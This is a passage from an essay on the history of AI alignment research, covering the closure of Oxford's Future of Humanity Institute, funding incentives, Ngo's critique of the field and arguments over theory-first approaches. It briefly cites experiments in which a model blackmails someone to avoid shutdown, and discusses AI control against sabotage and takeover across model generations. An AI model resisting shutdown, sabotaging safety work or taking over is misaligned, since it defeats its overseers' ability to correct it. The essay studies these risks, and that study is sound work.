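Short contracts made this much more damaging. FHI usually hired people for two or three years and offered an extension to perhaps 30 percent of them. If 40 people were all on first contracts and nobody could replace those who left, about 12 would remain after three years. FHI's staffing didn't follow this example exactly, because some senior staff had been there for more than a decade and the largest team, which worked on AI governance, left in 2021 to become an independent organization. But by June 2022 FHI had shrunk to its 2017 size. In *Thoughts at the End of an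 Era* (2024), a personal post written as FHI closed, Sandberg says the short contracts "really bit us once we could not hire".

Several attempts to rescue FHI failed. It asked Open Philanthropy to press Oxford's vice-chancellor for more autonomy, which was reportedly received badly. In August 2021 Owen Cotton-Barratt, who ran its programme for young researchers, resigned with a letter that praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership and criticized his management. Somebody passed the letter to the faculty, and Bostrom thinks it set FHI back by about a year. Senior staff discussed hiring a chief executive, moving to the physics faculty or leaving Oxford, which they were reluctant to do because they valued the connection with the university.

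In January 2023 Bostrom published, with an apology, an email he had sent to a transhumanist mailing list in 1996, after learning that a critic was about to release it. In it he claimed that Black people were less intelligent than white people, and used a racial slur. Oxford suspended him while it investigated. In August it told him that it didn't consider him a racist and believed his apology was sincere, and he returned to work. Late that year the faculty decided not to renew the remaining staff's contracts. One researcher, Lewis Hammond, learned of FHI's closure when an IT worker came to collect his computer in March 2024.

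### Explanations for the closure

Oxford has said very little about why it closed FHI. It told Ough that it regularly considers the best structures for its research and had decided on the closure as a result. *FHI (Future of Humanity Institute) has shut down (2005–2024)* reproduces a similar statement to a philosophy news site, in which Oxford called the decision difficult and thanked the researchers for an important contribution. Bostrom says the university gave him a more specific reason, that it lacked the "operational bandwidth" to manage FHI. Oxford hasn't contradicted him, but he is the only source for that explanation.

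Staff of the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) blame the faculty's administration for the institute's closure. The closing statement on FHI's website cites "increasing administrative headwinds", and Sandberg's final report describes a slow suffocation by bureaucracy. Sandberg also admits that FHI put too little effort into university politics and several times misjudged how other parts of Oxford would receive its messages. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a former senior staff member, says more bluntly that FHI kept suffering badly for being uncooperative.

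The freeze, the suspension and the end of the contracts are well documented, but the motives behind them are not. Every former staff member who spoke to Ough believed that the faculty meant the freeze to throttle FHI, but none of them had made that decision. The faculty's chair declined to comment, so Ough had to rely mainly on FHI's side. The magazine that published his first account discloses that it receives money from Open Philanthropy, FHI's largest funder. He still reports a good deal that is unflattering to Bostrom.

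Press coverage gave more attention to scandal. *The Guardian* described Bostrom in its headline as an "Elon Musk-backed philosopher", based on one donation, and its article recounted the troubles of the effective altruism movement. Bostrom's critics saw the email and the apology as evidence that eugenics motivated his concern for the distant future. The decision on contracts came within months of the investigation, so it is natural to suspect that the email caused FHI to close.

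But the freeze began more than two years before the email came out. In *FHI has shut down yesterday*, a commenter who had advised a review of FHI's place in Oxford describes relations as "already highly dysfunctional" before the controversy. Bostrom says he asked the university whether the email had affected the decision and was told it hadn't. An employer has reason to say that even if it's false, so the dates are better evidence. They show that the email didn't start the conflict. It may still have made FHI harder to save by depriving it of allies and, for about seven months, of its director.

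A few people did criticize the research. Carla Cremer, a former FHI research scholar, told Ough that much of it was low quality and perhaps even harmful, mainly because it treated AI, pandemics and other dangers separately instead of looking for their common causes. A commenter on the closure thought FHI had blurred the line between inquiry and activism, citing a proposal for a biosecurity institute as an example. An Oxford academic from another department had the impression that the philosophers had a low opinion of FHI.

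None of these complaints is about control, value loading or Armstrong's theorems. If the faculty did act on a low opinion of FHI's work, that opinion probably concerned the work as a whole. The Global Priorities Institute, which studied some of the same large questions in a more conventional academic style, belonged to the same faculty and outlasted FHI. Within four months of the closure, Oxford also announced a new AI laboratory in the faculty, with different staff. So the faculty evidently accepted AI as a subject, and the main problem seems to have been how FHI worked.

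### Where the alignment researchers went

The closure came too late to explain much of the change in alignment standards. By the time FHI closed in April 2024, Open Philanthropy's first call for deep learning projects was more than two years old, and developers had been training chatbots on human ratings for even longer. The freeze is a more plausible cause. MIRI started to scale back its research the year the freeze began, so young theorists lost two of their most likely employers at about the same time. But some of FHI's best-known alignment researchers had left before 2020, for reasons unrelated to the faculty.

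| Researcher | Work at FHI | Later | What is known of their standards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Dewey | Technical AI safety, from 2012 | Open Philanthropy | Wanted good grounds for confidence in an advanced AI, but gave MIRI's main approach about a 10 percent chance of helping |
| Jan Leike | Alignment | DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic | Judges alignment by measuring how models behave |
| Stuart Armstrong | Shutdown and learning preferences | Co-founded a start-up | Aims to build AI that is fundamentally safe |
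| Eric Drexler | Alternatives to AI agents | AI governance and strategy | Already doubted that superintelligence had to be an agent |

Dewey, Leike and Nick Beckstead all knew the case for theory well before they moved towards experiments, or towards funding them. Their careers fit poorly with the claim that strict standards faded because newcomers had never encountered them. Leike wrote his doctoral thesis under Marcus Hutter on idealized agents of the AIXI type, and then helped develop the method of training on human feedback. Dewey had worked alongside Bostrom and Armstrong for years before he assessed MIRI for Open Philanthropy, and he published his reasons for the move at length. Beckstead, who co-wrote the account of the risks in Open Philanthropy's 2021 call, had also been a researcher at FHI.

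Dewey and Beckstead seem to have been persuaded more than displaced. They still wanted justified confidence in advanced AI, but had mostly changed their minds about how to get it. Prestige and pay may also have drawn researchers to laboratories, and a short contract in Oxford competed poorly on both.

Armstrong is the clearest example of someone who kept the old aim. At FHI, he could spend months on a result like the one about irrational agents, which didn't offer anyone a product. But a start-up has to produce something that customers or investors will pay for, so it isn't an obvious place to prove that a popular approach can't work.

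FHI might not have kept defending strict standards even if Oxford had left it alone. Sandberg describes its usual method as taking up a neglected subject, showing that progress was possible, attracting other people to it and then moving on. Alignment was no longer neglected by 2020, and in its last years FHI was starting new work on the moral status of digital minds. Sandberg also thinks FHI's members may have come to share a picture of the future that was not challenged enough.

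FHI's governance researchers came out of the conflict better than its alignment researchers. The governance researchers left Oxford together in 2021, kept their team and agenda, and now form one of the leading organizations in their field. The alignment researchers left one at a time, for employers with different ideas of what counted as progress.

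## How lost standing can change a field's standards

Standing affects a field's standards through who gets paid, who teaches, what counts as a result, which problems outsiders can understand, and who is left to object. These influences can displace a standard without anyone refuting it, whether or not it deserved to go. Once FHI's alignment researchers worked for separate employers, each had new colleagues and a new idea of what a good year's work looked like, so their old questions could fade without any of them changing their minds.

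### Money and training

Wentworth's 2024 essay is the best-known account of how funding selects for easy problems. He compares alignment researchers to the man in the joke who looks for his keys under a streetlight because the light is better there. In his example, Alice quits after getting nowhere on a hard problem and Bob wins another grant for an easy one, but they never argue about which problem matters.

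A hypothetical example shows how quickly this could happen. Suppose 100 newcomers get six-month grants, half for a hard problem and half for an easy one. Ten percent of the people on the hard problem produce results, compared with 80 percent of those on the easy one, and funders renew only the grants that produced results. After one round, 5 people are left on the hard problem and 40 on the easy one, so the hard problem's share has dropped from 50 percent to 11 percent. Another round with the same success rates would bring it below 2 percent.

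A funder could defend this rule, because lack of progress is some evidence that a problem is intractable or badly posed. But a funder who follows it can't tell a problem that needs five years from one that nobody will ever solve. A more patient funder would fund more of the slow but solvable problems and also spend more on the unsolvable ones.

Wentworth wanted the field to recruit differently, seeking people who could make progress on hard problems and had roughly the technical grounding of a physics postdoc. In another 2024 essay, *The Median Researcher Problem*, he argues that a field's median researchers, rather than its best ones, mostly determine which ideas spread through it. If he's right, fast growth can change a field's standards even while its most respected members keep theirs.

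Training matters because most newcomers learn what the problem is from their first supervisor. MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers with established researchers, ran its first full-scale cohort in the summer of 2022. According to *Sam Marks*, a researcher profile by MATS, that cohort had 31 fellows and 7 mentors, from organizations that included OpenAI, EleutherAI, MIRI, Aligned AI and ARC. Aligned AI is Stuart Armstrong's start-up, and ARC, the Alignment Research Center, is where Christiano did his mathematical work. Three of these five organizations had strong ties to theory. Open Philanthropy had already left theory out of its first deep learning funding call by then, so theorists did not lose grants and students at the same time.

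A programme with four or five fellows to each mentor can lose a subject when a few mentors leave. MIRI hasn't had a permanent agent foundations team to supply mentors since 2024, though the team's former members can still teach. Counting the mentors on each topic in each cohort would show when newcomers stopped meeting people who held the old criteria.

Newcomers also learn a field's standards from what training programmes expect of them in the first week. A commenter on *What just happened?* thinks many junior researchers wasted their time on AI control, which aims to guard against sabotage by models. Redwood Research had taken up control for reasons specific to its position and its view of the strategic situation, and the newcomers copied the work without knowing those reasons. The commenter blames small grants and training programmes that have people building things by the third day, when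 they might have done better to read for six weeks, and suspects that mentors would have welcomed the reading if anyone had dared to propose it. If so, newcomers were deferring to a standard that their seniors didn't hold.

### What counts as a result

Ngo thinks academic norms push people towards ideas that fit into a single paper and that the author can defend on the spot. Newton and Darwin, by contrast, developed their theories in books and letters. Ngo's example of the modern norms' effect is reinforcement learning theory, which until recently dealt almost entirely with worlds small enough to list in a table, because people could prove things about them.

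Alignment researchers ran into this norm when they tried to publish. A conference chair rejected a paper by Ngo, Lawrence Chan and Sören Mindermann for being "too speculative", although the reviewers liked it. ICLR, another leading machine learning conference, accepted it in 2024. The norm only delayed the paper, but a delay of a year or so matters to a student who needs publications to get a job.

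Restating an idea so that reviewers will accept it can change the idea. Ngo (2026), in *The ML ontology and the alignment ontology*, describes years of effort to restate alignment concepts in terms that machine learning researchers already used. Some of these researchers struggled to make sense of even giving an AI an instruction in plain English, because in their framework a programmer specifies goals through a reward function.

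Ngo's main example of a bad translation is "goal misgeneralization". Suppose a program learns a game in which a coin always lies at the right-hand end of the level, and it still runs to the right when somebody moves the coin. Calling this a failure to generalize correctly suggests a familiar remedy, such as training on levels with the coin in other places. But the training data fit "get the coin" and "go right" equally well, so nothing in them makes one generalization correct. The theorists asked what would make a system have one goal rather than the other. A researcher can reduce the error rate to zero on every level anyone has thought of without answering that question.

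Ngo thinks translation can help. He says putting one idea in machine learning terms seems to have helped Owain Evans do interesting experiments, and that machine learning researchers are good at making alignment researchers more precise. But he complains that people exposed half-formed ideas to this kind of scrutiny too early, and says that both he and Open Philanthropy pushed for them to do so.

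In the discussion of *What just happened?*, the head of Anthropic's scalable oversight team reports publishing less than before. Some of the work is too mundane to write up, and some would reveal how Anthropic trains its models. Other work makes the models more valuable, so publishing it would mean a fight with colleagues who care more about the commercial race. Outsiders therefore see a skewed sample of what such a team considers progress.

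### Problems that outsiders can see

In *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, Wei Dai (2025) divides problems by whether the people who decide on deployment can recognize them. Company leaders and policymakers understand a legible problem well enough that they probably won't deploy a system, or allow others to, until the problem is solved. An illegible problem is obscure or commonly overlooked, so they may deploy or allow deployment while it remains unsolved.

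Dai therefore concludes that much of the field's work may be harmful. Suppose a company will deploy a powerful system as soon as it solves a visible problem, which will take six years, and that an invisible problem will take ten. The company will deploy four years before the invisible problem is solved. If safety researchers help it solve the visible problem in four years, it will deploy six years too early. On these assumptions, their success makes things worse, and the company had a strong incentive to solve the visible problem without them.

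The argument depends on the visible problem delaying deployment. It's weaker if companies would deploy anyway, since a partial fix is then better than none. Demonstrations are still useful even if the argument is right, because they can make an illegible problem legible.

Anthropic's blackmail experiments seem to have been meant for an audience outside the field. Willison (2026) quotes a member of the company's alignment-science team, who told the journalist Gideon Lewis-Kraus that the point was "to have something to describe to policymakers", with results visceral enough to reach people who had never thought about misalignment. A policymaker can picture a machine that blackmails somebody to avoid being shut down much more easily than an agent that prefers, by one point in a hundred, to build machinery with no working off switch.

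People who learn about a problem from a vivid example may mistake the example for the whole problem. Once models stop blackmailing anyone in the staged scenario, a policymaker could reasonably think the problem is solved. MIRI's researchers had asked for an agent with no motive to resist, and the absence of a motive is difficult to show in a briefing.

Dai's distinction doesn't separate real but obscure problems from confused ones. Confused problems are also hard to explain to policymakers, and a theorist who has made no progress can always say that outsiders don't understand the question.

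### Who is left to object

A standard lasts only if someone objects when people ignore it. Some of those who might have objected to the drift away from theory had moved into policy, others stayed where they were but said nothing, and MIRI had kept its research private for years.

Ngo gives himself as an example. While writing *What just happened?*, he reread an old post by Adam Shimi that criticized the alignment community's reluctance to challenge OpenAI, and found that he had strongly downvoted it at the time. He thinks he did so because he was afraid the community would alienate OpenAI. Downvotes make a post less prominent on LessWrong, so his vote slightly reduced the number of people who saw the criticism.

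One downvote proves nothing, and Ngo is reconstructing his motives years later. But the example shows why counting veterans isn't enough, since a field can keep employing all its critics and still lose their criticism.

MIRI's leaders have kept objecting, more loudly than before, but they now mostly address governments and the public. A grant applicant or MATS fellow who proposes a purely behavioural test doesn't have to answer their objections.

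### Persuasion, entry and exit

In a hypothetical field of 60 researchers, 30 think that solving alignment requires a theory. The field then grows to 1,000. All 60 stay and nobody changes their mind, but none of the 940 newcomers adopts this view. The share of researchers who hold it falls from 50 percent to 3 percent.

Real fields also lose people, and some people do change their minds. To separate these effects, let *a* be the share of those who stay that held the criterion at the start, and *b* the share of the same people that holds it at the end. Let *c* be its share among those who leave, and *d* its share among those who join. If a fraction *x* of the old field leaves, and newcomers make up a fraction *y* of the new one, then

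change in share = (b − a) + y(d − b) + x(a − c)

The first term is persuasion, the second is entry and the third is exit. Two very different histories can have the same beginning and end:

| | Growth alone | All three at work |
|---|---|---|
| People who leave | None | 20, of whom 15 hold the criterion |
| People who stay | 60, of whom 30 hold it throughout | 40, of whom 15 hold it at first and 10 at the end |
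| People who join | 940, none of whom hold it | 960, of whom 20 hold it |
| Share at the end | 30 of 1,000 | 30 of 1,000 |
| Effect of persuasion | 0 | −12.5 points |
| Effect of entry | −47 points | −22 points |
| Effect of exit | 0 | −12.5 points |

The split depends partly on the accounting method. In the second history, five people changed their minds, and the formula assigns them 12.5 points because they were an eighth of those who stayed. If all five had kept their view, the final share would have been 3.5 percent instead of 3. In a field that has grown this much, veterans' opinions have little direct effect on the average, though they matter more if the veterans are the ones teaching.

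Growth rates limit the composition effect. The technical staff of safety organizations roughly doubled between 2022 and 2025. If everyone who held a criterion in 2022 had stayed and kept it, that growth could at most have halved the share of staff who held it. So growth in those three years can't by itself have nearly eliminated a common view. Either the view was already rare by 2022 because of earlier growth, or people who held it left or changed their minds.

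Measuring persuasion would require asking the same people the same question several years apart, or comparing dated statements by named researchers. Measuring entry would require surveying newcomers on arrival and again after training, since a student who arrives with no opinion and forms one during training may have been persuaded by a good argument. For exit, the useful evidence would be the rates at which theorists and experimenters leave, along with interviews with those who left, since conference surveys would miss them.

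Individual cases can be hard to classify even with good records. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that Adrià Garriga-Alonso quit an AI safety job because he thought current strategies would be enough and there was "no point" in doing more speculative alignment work. His case counts as both persuasion and exit. David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50 percent to 5–8 percent, even assuming no further progress on alignment. He changed his forecast, but it is unclear whether he also changed his view of what a solution requires.

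Ngo moved the other way. He was fairly dismissive of agent foundations for his first five years in AI safety and took it up about two years ago, after working as an engineer, a forecaster and a governance researcher. He would once have counted as a newcomer who lacked the criterion, but he has since been persuaded to adopt it. There can't have been many like him, but such cases show that the old arguments can still persuade someone who hears them, even when money and posts are short.

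### Prestige and the norms of machine learning

Ngo's 2026 essays make the fullest case that standing displaced argument. He thinks alignment began as an attempt to found a new science whose concepts would eventually replace those AI researchers were using. Its leaders then sought the approval of prestigious people, first in Silicon Valley and later in academic machine learning, and gave up some of that ambition to get it. His main example is Karnofsky, who waited for impressive people to endorse MIRI's warnings before accepting them, and still directed most of Open Philanthropy's early AI safety money to better-known institutions.

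In *What just happened?*, Ngo describes how the test for good research changed. At MIRI, deconfusion research passed if it made people less confused about the problem. As the effective altruism movement gained influence in the field, researchers increasingly defended a project by its likely consequences, and asked whether it would help alignment more than it sped up AI in general. Ngo thinks this test is too easy to pass, because the future could go in so many ways that an ingenious person can find a scenario in which almost any project helps.

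By Ngo's account, Christiano, Geoffrey Irving and Leike each went on to propose a way for people at the companies to supervise AI systems on tasks too hard for people to check unaided. They treated training on human feedback as a first step towards these proposals. This training made chatbots far more useful, but Ngo thinks the work mostly never moved past that first step. Anthropic's first paper presented building a helpful, honest and harmless assistant as a way to "tackle alignment directly". By then, it had become difficult to distinguish the product from the criterion for success in alignment.

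Ngo's history is detailed, and he is unusually frank about his own part in it, but his causal argument has gaps. Although he shows that researchers deferred to prestigious people and that their aims changed, many also had a good reason to change, because deep learning was working and few people had expected it to go so far without new theory. He judges motives partly by whether an argument looks bad in hindsight, which is hard on anyone who was honestly wrong. He also acknowledges that, as an agent foundations researcher, he could be accused of promoting his own line of work.

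Wei Dai raised a different objection in the discussion of the first essay. He thinks people are generally bad at strategy and that MIRI was no exception, because around 2013 it was planning to build a self-improving Friendly AI with a small team that might include only one philosopher. Ngo answered that the plan would at least have failed gracefully, because its first step was to solve agent foundations. Even so, Dai's point makes it harder to attribute MIRI's low standing to snobbery alone, since a funder could admire MIRI's foresight and still not want to pay for that plan.

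### Two replies to Ngo

The head of Anthropic's scalable oversight team wrote the most substantial defence of current practice. Ngo calls this person Sam, probably Sam Marks, whom MATS lists as head of the company's Cognitive Oversight team. Scalable oversight once meant the supervision methods that Christiano and others had proposed. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) uses the term for the whole research area of aligning models smarter than people, so in that sense the team works on a problem close to the one MIRI started with.

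Ngo criticized Christiano for working on human feedback instead of going straight to more ambitious methods such as debate, in which two AI systems argue and a person judges. Marks, if the attribution is correct, thinks Ngo has the wrong picture of science, because a scientist has to understand the simple method first. Otherwise, if debate seemed to work, nobody could tell whether the arguing had helped or whether the human judgements alone were enough to explain the result.

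He also thinks Ngo undervalues visible progress and glamorizes less visible progress. Researchers can easily fool themselves about which insights are real, he argues, and practical applications are a good test. He notes that Ngo praises interpretability, though many people who work on it consider their field unhealthy and full of illusory progress. Ngo answered that he mostly admired the field's earlier work, and that researchers in other fields have taken decades to recognize breakthroughs. Both may be right about science in general, but that doesn't help much in deciding whether a particular theorem is a breakthrough.

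This is a reasoned argument for the standards that Ngo attributes to deference. Someone could explain it to newcomers in an afternoon, and it would persuade many of them. The lost-standing explanation holds only if such people adopted their standards without hearing a good argument, and at least one person in a very influential job has a good argument ready.

Marks went on to sketch what would have to happen for the companies' plan to succeed. For each generation of AI, from the first onwards:

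1. that generation does not take over;
2. it gives people enough help to make sure that both conditions hold for the next generation.

The second condition requires a system that is good at safety work and doesn't sabotage it. MIRI had studied a similar chain, in which each agent must vouch for a more capable successor. MIRI wanted a theorem that covered every step, while Marks would have people check each step with help from the previous system. The risk still compounds from one generation to the next, as it did for Yudkowsky's self-rewriting system.

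Ngo objected that nobody has a reliable signal of how close a takeover is, so developers could keep believing the first condition was secure until it failed. Marks had partly allowed for this by saying that the reasons systems don't take over will change. Current systems are incapable of it, but later ones will be capable, and people will depend on safeguards and on the systems not being disposed to take over.

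Jan Kulveit, who works with the Alignment of Complex Systems group in Prague, agreed with much of Ngo's diagnosis but doubted that people could stick to the remedy. At a retreat in early 2023, his group discussed how language models might do better with space to work through problems and with better software around them. They thought publishing these ideas would speed up AI, so they wrote nothing and went back to the theory of agents made up of other agents. Kulveit says a group gets almost no credit for a step it didn't take. If his group had pursued those ideas, it might have grown and its members might have become better known. Instead, it had trouble keeping people and raising money, though its funding has improved in 2026.

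His comment adds a named group that says it suffered the consequences, which Wentworth's story lacks. But this is the group's own account. Anyone can claim to have held back a good idea, and funders may have had other reasons for hesitating.

Another of Kulveit's claims makes it even harder to separate persuasion, entry and exit. He thinks few people tell themselves that they are doing something harmful for money or status. Instead, their beliefs shift until the rewarding choice looks acceptable or even helpful, and more intelligent people find more sophisticated justifications. A survey would count such a person as persuaded, and the person would agree. One commenter wrote that a job making AI more capable would very likely pay ten times as much as their current job, but that staying alive mattered more. Another commenter cited this reply as evidence that not everyone rationalizes.

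The timing of researchers' changes of mind might help show whether incentives or arguments persuaded them. If they usually abandon a demanding criterion in the year after they join a company, incentives are a likely cause. If they abandon it first and then look for a job that suits their new opinion, argument is more likely. It would be better to compare researchers who joined with those who turned down similar offers, although those who declined probably held the criterion more firmly to begin with.

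### Dead stars and perceptrons

In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, the economists Pierre Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Joshua Graff Zivin (2019) measured what happens to a field when it suddenly loses a leader. They studied 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active in research. They used an algorithm that finds related articles to map the small subfields around each scientist's work, and compared these with similar subfields whose leading scientists had lived.

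After a star died, the star's former collaborators published less in the subfield. People who had never worked with the star published 8.6 percent more there, on average, than they otherwise would have. These outsiders drew on different earlier research, and their papers were disproportionately likely to become highly cited. Few of the stars had held posts that let them block rivals' grants or papers, so outsiders seem to have stayed away mostly because they were reluctant to challenge the stars.

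This is good evidence that standing affects which ideas a field pursues, because a scientist's early death has little to do with whether their ideas were right. It supports the theorists less than they might like, since the biologists' subfields apparently gained from losing their leaders, and someone could argue that alignment likewise gained after MIRI. The effect is also modest. Outsiders' papers rose by 8.6 percent, a far smaller change than in alignment, where experimenters came to outnumber theorists many times over.

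The comparison fails in other ways too. MIRI's leaders are alive and gave up on their research after judging that it had gone badly, so their departure wasn't independent of the quality of their ideas. MIRI never had the authority over machine learning that these biologists had over their subfields. Azoulay and colleagues counted papers and citations, which could rise or fall without any change in what biologists consider a solved problem.

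The perceptron controversy is closer in subject to AI alignment. A perceptron is a simple neural network that Frank Rosenblatt developed in the late 1950s. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published a book of proofs about what perceptrons can't do. In the usual telling, the proofs halted research on neural networks until the 1980s.

The best-known limitation is that a single perceptron unit with two inputs, each 0 or 1, cannot compute whether exactly one of them is 1. The unit multiplies the inputs by weights *v* and *w* and outputs yes if the total exceeds a threshold *t*. Outputting no for two zeros requires *t* to be at least 0. Outputting yes when either input alone is 1 requires *v* and *w* each to be greater than *t*. Then *v* + *w* is greater than 2*t*, which is at least *t*, so the unit also wrongly outputs yes when both inputs are 1. A network with one more layer of units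 does not have this limitation.

In *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy* (1996), Mikel Olazaran reconstructed the episode from documents and interviews with participants. He found that researchers at the time could read the proofs in more than one way. The proofs were correct, but they covered a limited class of machines and fell well short of showing that people should abandon neural networks. In his account, that conclusion became the official reading because researchers with a rival approach, programming computers to manipulate symbols, were establishing themselves and gaining control of money and authority. People rewrote the history when neural networks revived in the 1980s.

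Something similar may have happened to theory-first alignment. Critics made the sound objection that HRAD probably wouldn't help with deep learning, and onlookers extended it to the whole demand for an explanation. If Olazaran is right, a shift in standing can determine how far people take a sound argument.

Such a shift has also favored theory. Rif Saurous, who was a graduate student in a leading machine learning laboratory at MIT from 1997 to 2002, recalls that his colleagues more or less explicitly dismissed neural networks as the way forward. Yann LeCun, with whom they were friendly, showed them impressive results, but when they tried to reproduce his work, their networks failed to train. So they kept to methods that had better theory and were easier to train, and those two advantages reinforced each other. About ten years later, faster chips and other people's results proved them wrong.

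Both of these stories are about neural networks, which people remember because they succeeded. Historians seldom study approaches that lost their funding and turned out to be worthless, so the cases they do study make neglected ideas look better than they are. Neural networks also recovered by doing things that rival methods couldn't. A success criterion can't recover that way because it isn't a method for building systems. Its defenders would have to show that systems that don't meet it go wrong, but the systems MIRI's criteria were written for don't exist yet.

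## The case that theory lost the argument

Some of the critics' reasons for rejecting theory-first research were good. They argued that people would build advanced AI by scaling known methods, that intelligence may have no simple theory, that language models grasp human values better than early writers expected, that gradual progress lets people find and fix errors, and that agent foundations produced little that engineers could use. Such an argument may show that a success criterion was wrong, or only that one method of meeting it won't work or that nobody needs to meet it yet. The failure of a research programme doesn't show that its goal was unnecessary, but evidence that people can keep very capable systems safe without reaching that goal would.

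### Four cases for HRAD

HRAD's supporters gave several answers about what it was supposed to achieve, which makes it hard to say what the critics refuted. *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path* (Rice and Manheim, 2022) sorts these answers into four cases.

| Case | What HRAD would provide | Who made the case |
|---|---|---|
| Incidental utility | Some useful understanding, with no claim that it matters more than other research | Wei Dai, about decision theory |
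| Deconfusion | Clearer ideas about agency, without which nobody could align advanced AI | Yudkowsky, Soares, Demski and others at MIRI |
| Precise specification | A theory exact enough to build at least one advanced AI from the ground up | Demski, who expects this to be possible but doesn't necessarily claim to be working on it |
| Prediction | A theory exact enough to predict roughly what any agent will do, even an opaque neural network | Wentworth, and apparently nobody at MIRI |

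Precise specification and prediction are both special cases of deconfusion. Prediction is much more ambitious because it requires a theory that works for whatever AI somebody else builds, while a builder needs only one design that people understand. Rice's theorem rules out a general procedure for answering nontrivial yes-or-no questions about the behaviour of every possible program, but it might still be possible to predict roughly how the agents people are likely to build will behave.

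Rice and Manheim combine the cases into a logical formula in which HRAD is promising if AI safety matters, machine learning safety research is unlikely to succeed, and at least one of three claims is true: an imprecise theory would help, a precise theory exists and would help, or a theory can predict arbitrary agents. A critic who attacks the last three claims has to refute all of them, and many critics attacked only precise theories. Showing that machine learning safety research will succeed, however, would be enough on its own. The case from incidental utility would still hold, but it never gave anyone a reason to make theory a condition of success.

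### AI from known methods

Christiano's November 2016 argument about prosaic AI didn't depend on confidence in his forecast. He thought there was a more than 10 percent chance that people would build AGI without learning anything fundamentally new about intelligence. He also guessed that an hour of alignment research was perhaps ten times as valuable if AI arrived within 15 years, and he thought prosaic AI was much more likely in that case. In a simplified calculation, a 10 percent chance of early prosaic AI, weighted by ten, counts slightly more than a 90 percent chance of something later, weighted by one. Researchers could also start immediately, because most alignment proposals didn't depend on details that nobody knew yet.

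Some people at MIRI replied that aligning prosaic AI was probably infeasible. Christiano thought nobody could be confident of that, because the claim covers every method anyone might ever invent, like the claim that nobody will ever break into a certain computer. He also thought strong evidence of infeasibility would be extremely valuable, because it would give governments and researchers a reason to coordinate. MIRI later asked them to coordinate without evidence that strong.

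Christiano's forecast was right, and it seriously weakened the case for precise specification. Few people will wait for a theory of how to build an agent if they can build one sooner by scaling. But he didn't think prosaic AI would be safe by default. He imagined a company run by an AI that learns to maximize profit, where the shareholders benefit only as long as they control the AI's hardware and rewards. He thought having such an AI might make alignment research several times more efficient, but wouldn't be enough to show people what to do if they had no idea how to proceed before.

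His argument therefore refutes a method, but not the demand for an explanation. It even makes the prediction case more attractive, because a useful theory now has to apply to networks that someone else trained. *What just happened?* faults both Christiano and MIRI for overlooking this, since both treated understanding intelligence mainly as a way to build AI from scratch.

Soares had adapted by 2023. In *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies*, he asks for a science of artificial minds and calls research on the insides of existing networks an important foundation for it. Researchers could show that they understand a trained network by hand-writing small programs that do what parts of it do, and by predicting its strange failures before anyone finds them. He wants several teams with competing theories of what will happen when people scale the networks up. None of this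 requires a theory of ideal agents, so even Soares, who helped write the original agenda, had separated the criterion from HRAD.

### Whether intelligence has a simple theory

HRAD might also fail because there is no precise theory of reasoning to find. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, expects that MIRI's theories will always be too imprecise to build much else on. Rice and Manheim illustrate the precision he has in mind with economics, where a precise theory could start from one person's preferences and explain markets, then inflation, without breaking down. HRAD would similarly have to start from a theory of reasoning and explain machine learning, then advanced AI. Christiano also suspected that the details of good reasoning are messy. The success of deep learning supports Shah and Christiano, because engineers built highly capable systems from data and computing power without finding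 elegant principles of thought.

Ngo answers that people could have said the same about physics before Newton or biology before Darwin. People working in a field can't easily tell whether it is messy or just not yet understood. He grants that some fields have stayed messy, and a list of the sciences where a simple theory turned up is little help in estimating the odds that the next field will have one.

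In the log of a 2021 discussion between Shah and Yudkowsky, Ngo said he couldn't tell whether consequentialism, Yudkowsky's term for planning that works backwards from a desired outcome, was definite enough to predict anything. He compared it to George Soros's theory of reflexivity, which can seem to explain a great deal after the fact, and asked for impressive predictions that Yudkowsky had made in advance. Yudkowsky thought this was the wrong test. He said people don't expect calculus itself to predict how the planets move, and only check whether the planets move as a particular use of calculus assumes. Ngo agreed about calculus, because everyone can see exactly how it applies to planets, but said he couldn't see exactly how consequentialism applies.

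Some of MIRI's researchers never relied on a simple theory. Demski says he doesn't believe there is one true rationality to discover. He works on agent foundations because he is confused about agency, and he thinks safety research is fairly hopeless while people remain so confused. Shah replies that clearer thinking helps when it is directly about safety. For example, he thinks it was important to correct the assumption that people could always unplug a dangerous AI. A better understanding of how an ideal agent handles uncertainty is several steps further from any system engineers will build, and he doubts it would still help after those steps.

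Soares agrees with the critics that existing AI is a mess. He expects that anyone who saw in detail how a language model works would be horrified by the coincidences and hacks that keep it running. The critics take this as a reason to stop looking for a theory of agents, while Soares takes it as a reason not to scale the system up. If he's right about the mess, explaining why a system is safe may be very hard, but that difficulty doesn't make the system any safer.

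This argument bears on precise specification and prediction, and it could make MIRI's criterion useless in practice if nobody could ever satisfy it. A weaker theoretical standard might still be possible. One theorist would ideally like a proof that a practical algorithm is aligned, but would accept a proof about an impractical algorithm along with good reasons to think the practical one behaves similarly. Reinforcement learning already has such a pair. Q-learning provably converges on the right answers, and engineers modeled deep Q-learning on it, although deep Q-learning has no such proof.

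### What language models know about human values

In 2019 Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Yann LeCun debated whether people would ever get AI to understand human values. Transformer explains that this seemed difficult at the time because leading systems such as AlphaGo Zero learned by playing millions of games against themselves, and it wasn't clear how anyone would teach human values that way. Language models instead begin by learning to predict an enormous amount of human writing, and in the process they pick up a good deal about what people care about.

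Matthew Barnett argued in 2023 that MIRI should change its mind because of what GPT-4 can do. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, he separates getting an AI to understand human values, specifying those values, and getting the AI to care about them. He accepts that MIRI never thought understanding would be the obstacle. But he recalls MIRI heavily emphasizing specification, the task of stating which outcomes are good, and he thinks GPT-4 can do this almost as well as an average person.

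MIRI's defenders answer that an AI can know what people want and still not pursue it, and they had said so before GPT-4 came out. Soares wrote in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022) that aiming an AGI at anything at all looked harder than deciding where to aim it. In his view, a model that answers moral questions well has mostly shown that it can predict what people would say. One defender recalls forecasting, in late 2021 or early 2022, that language models would find ethical questions no harder than any others. As another reader pointed out, GPT-3 was already available by then, so that forecast doesn't show what MIRI expected in the 2000s.

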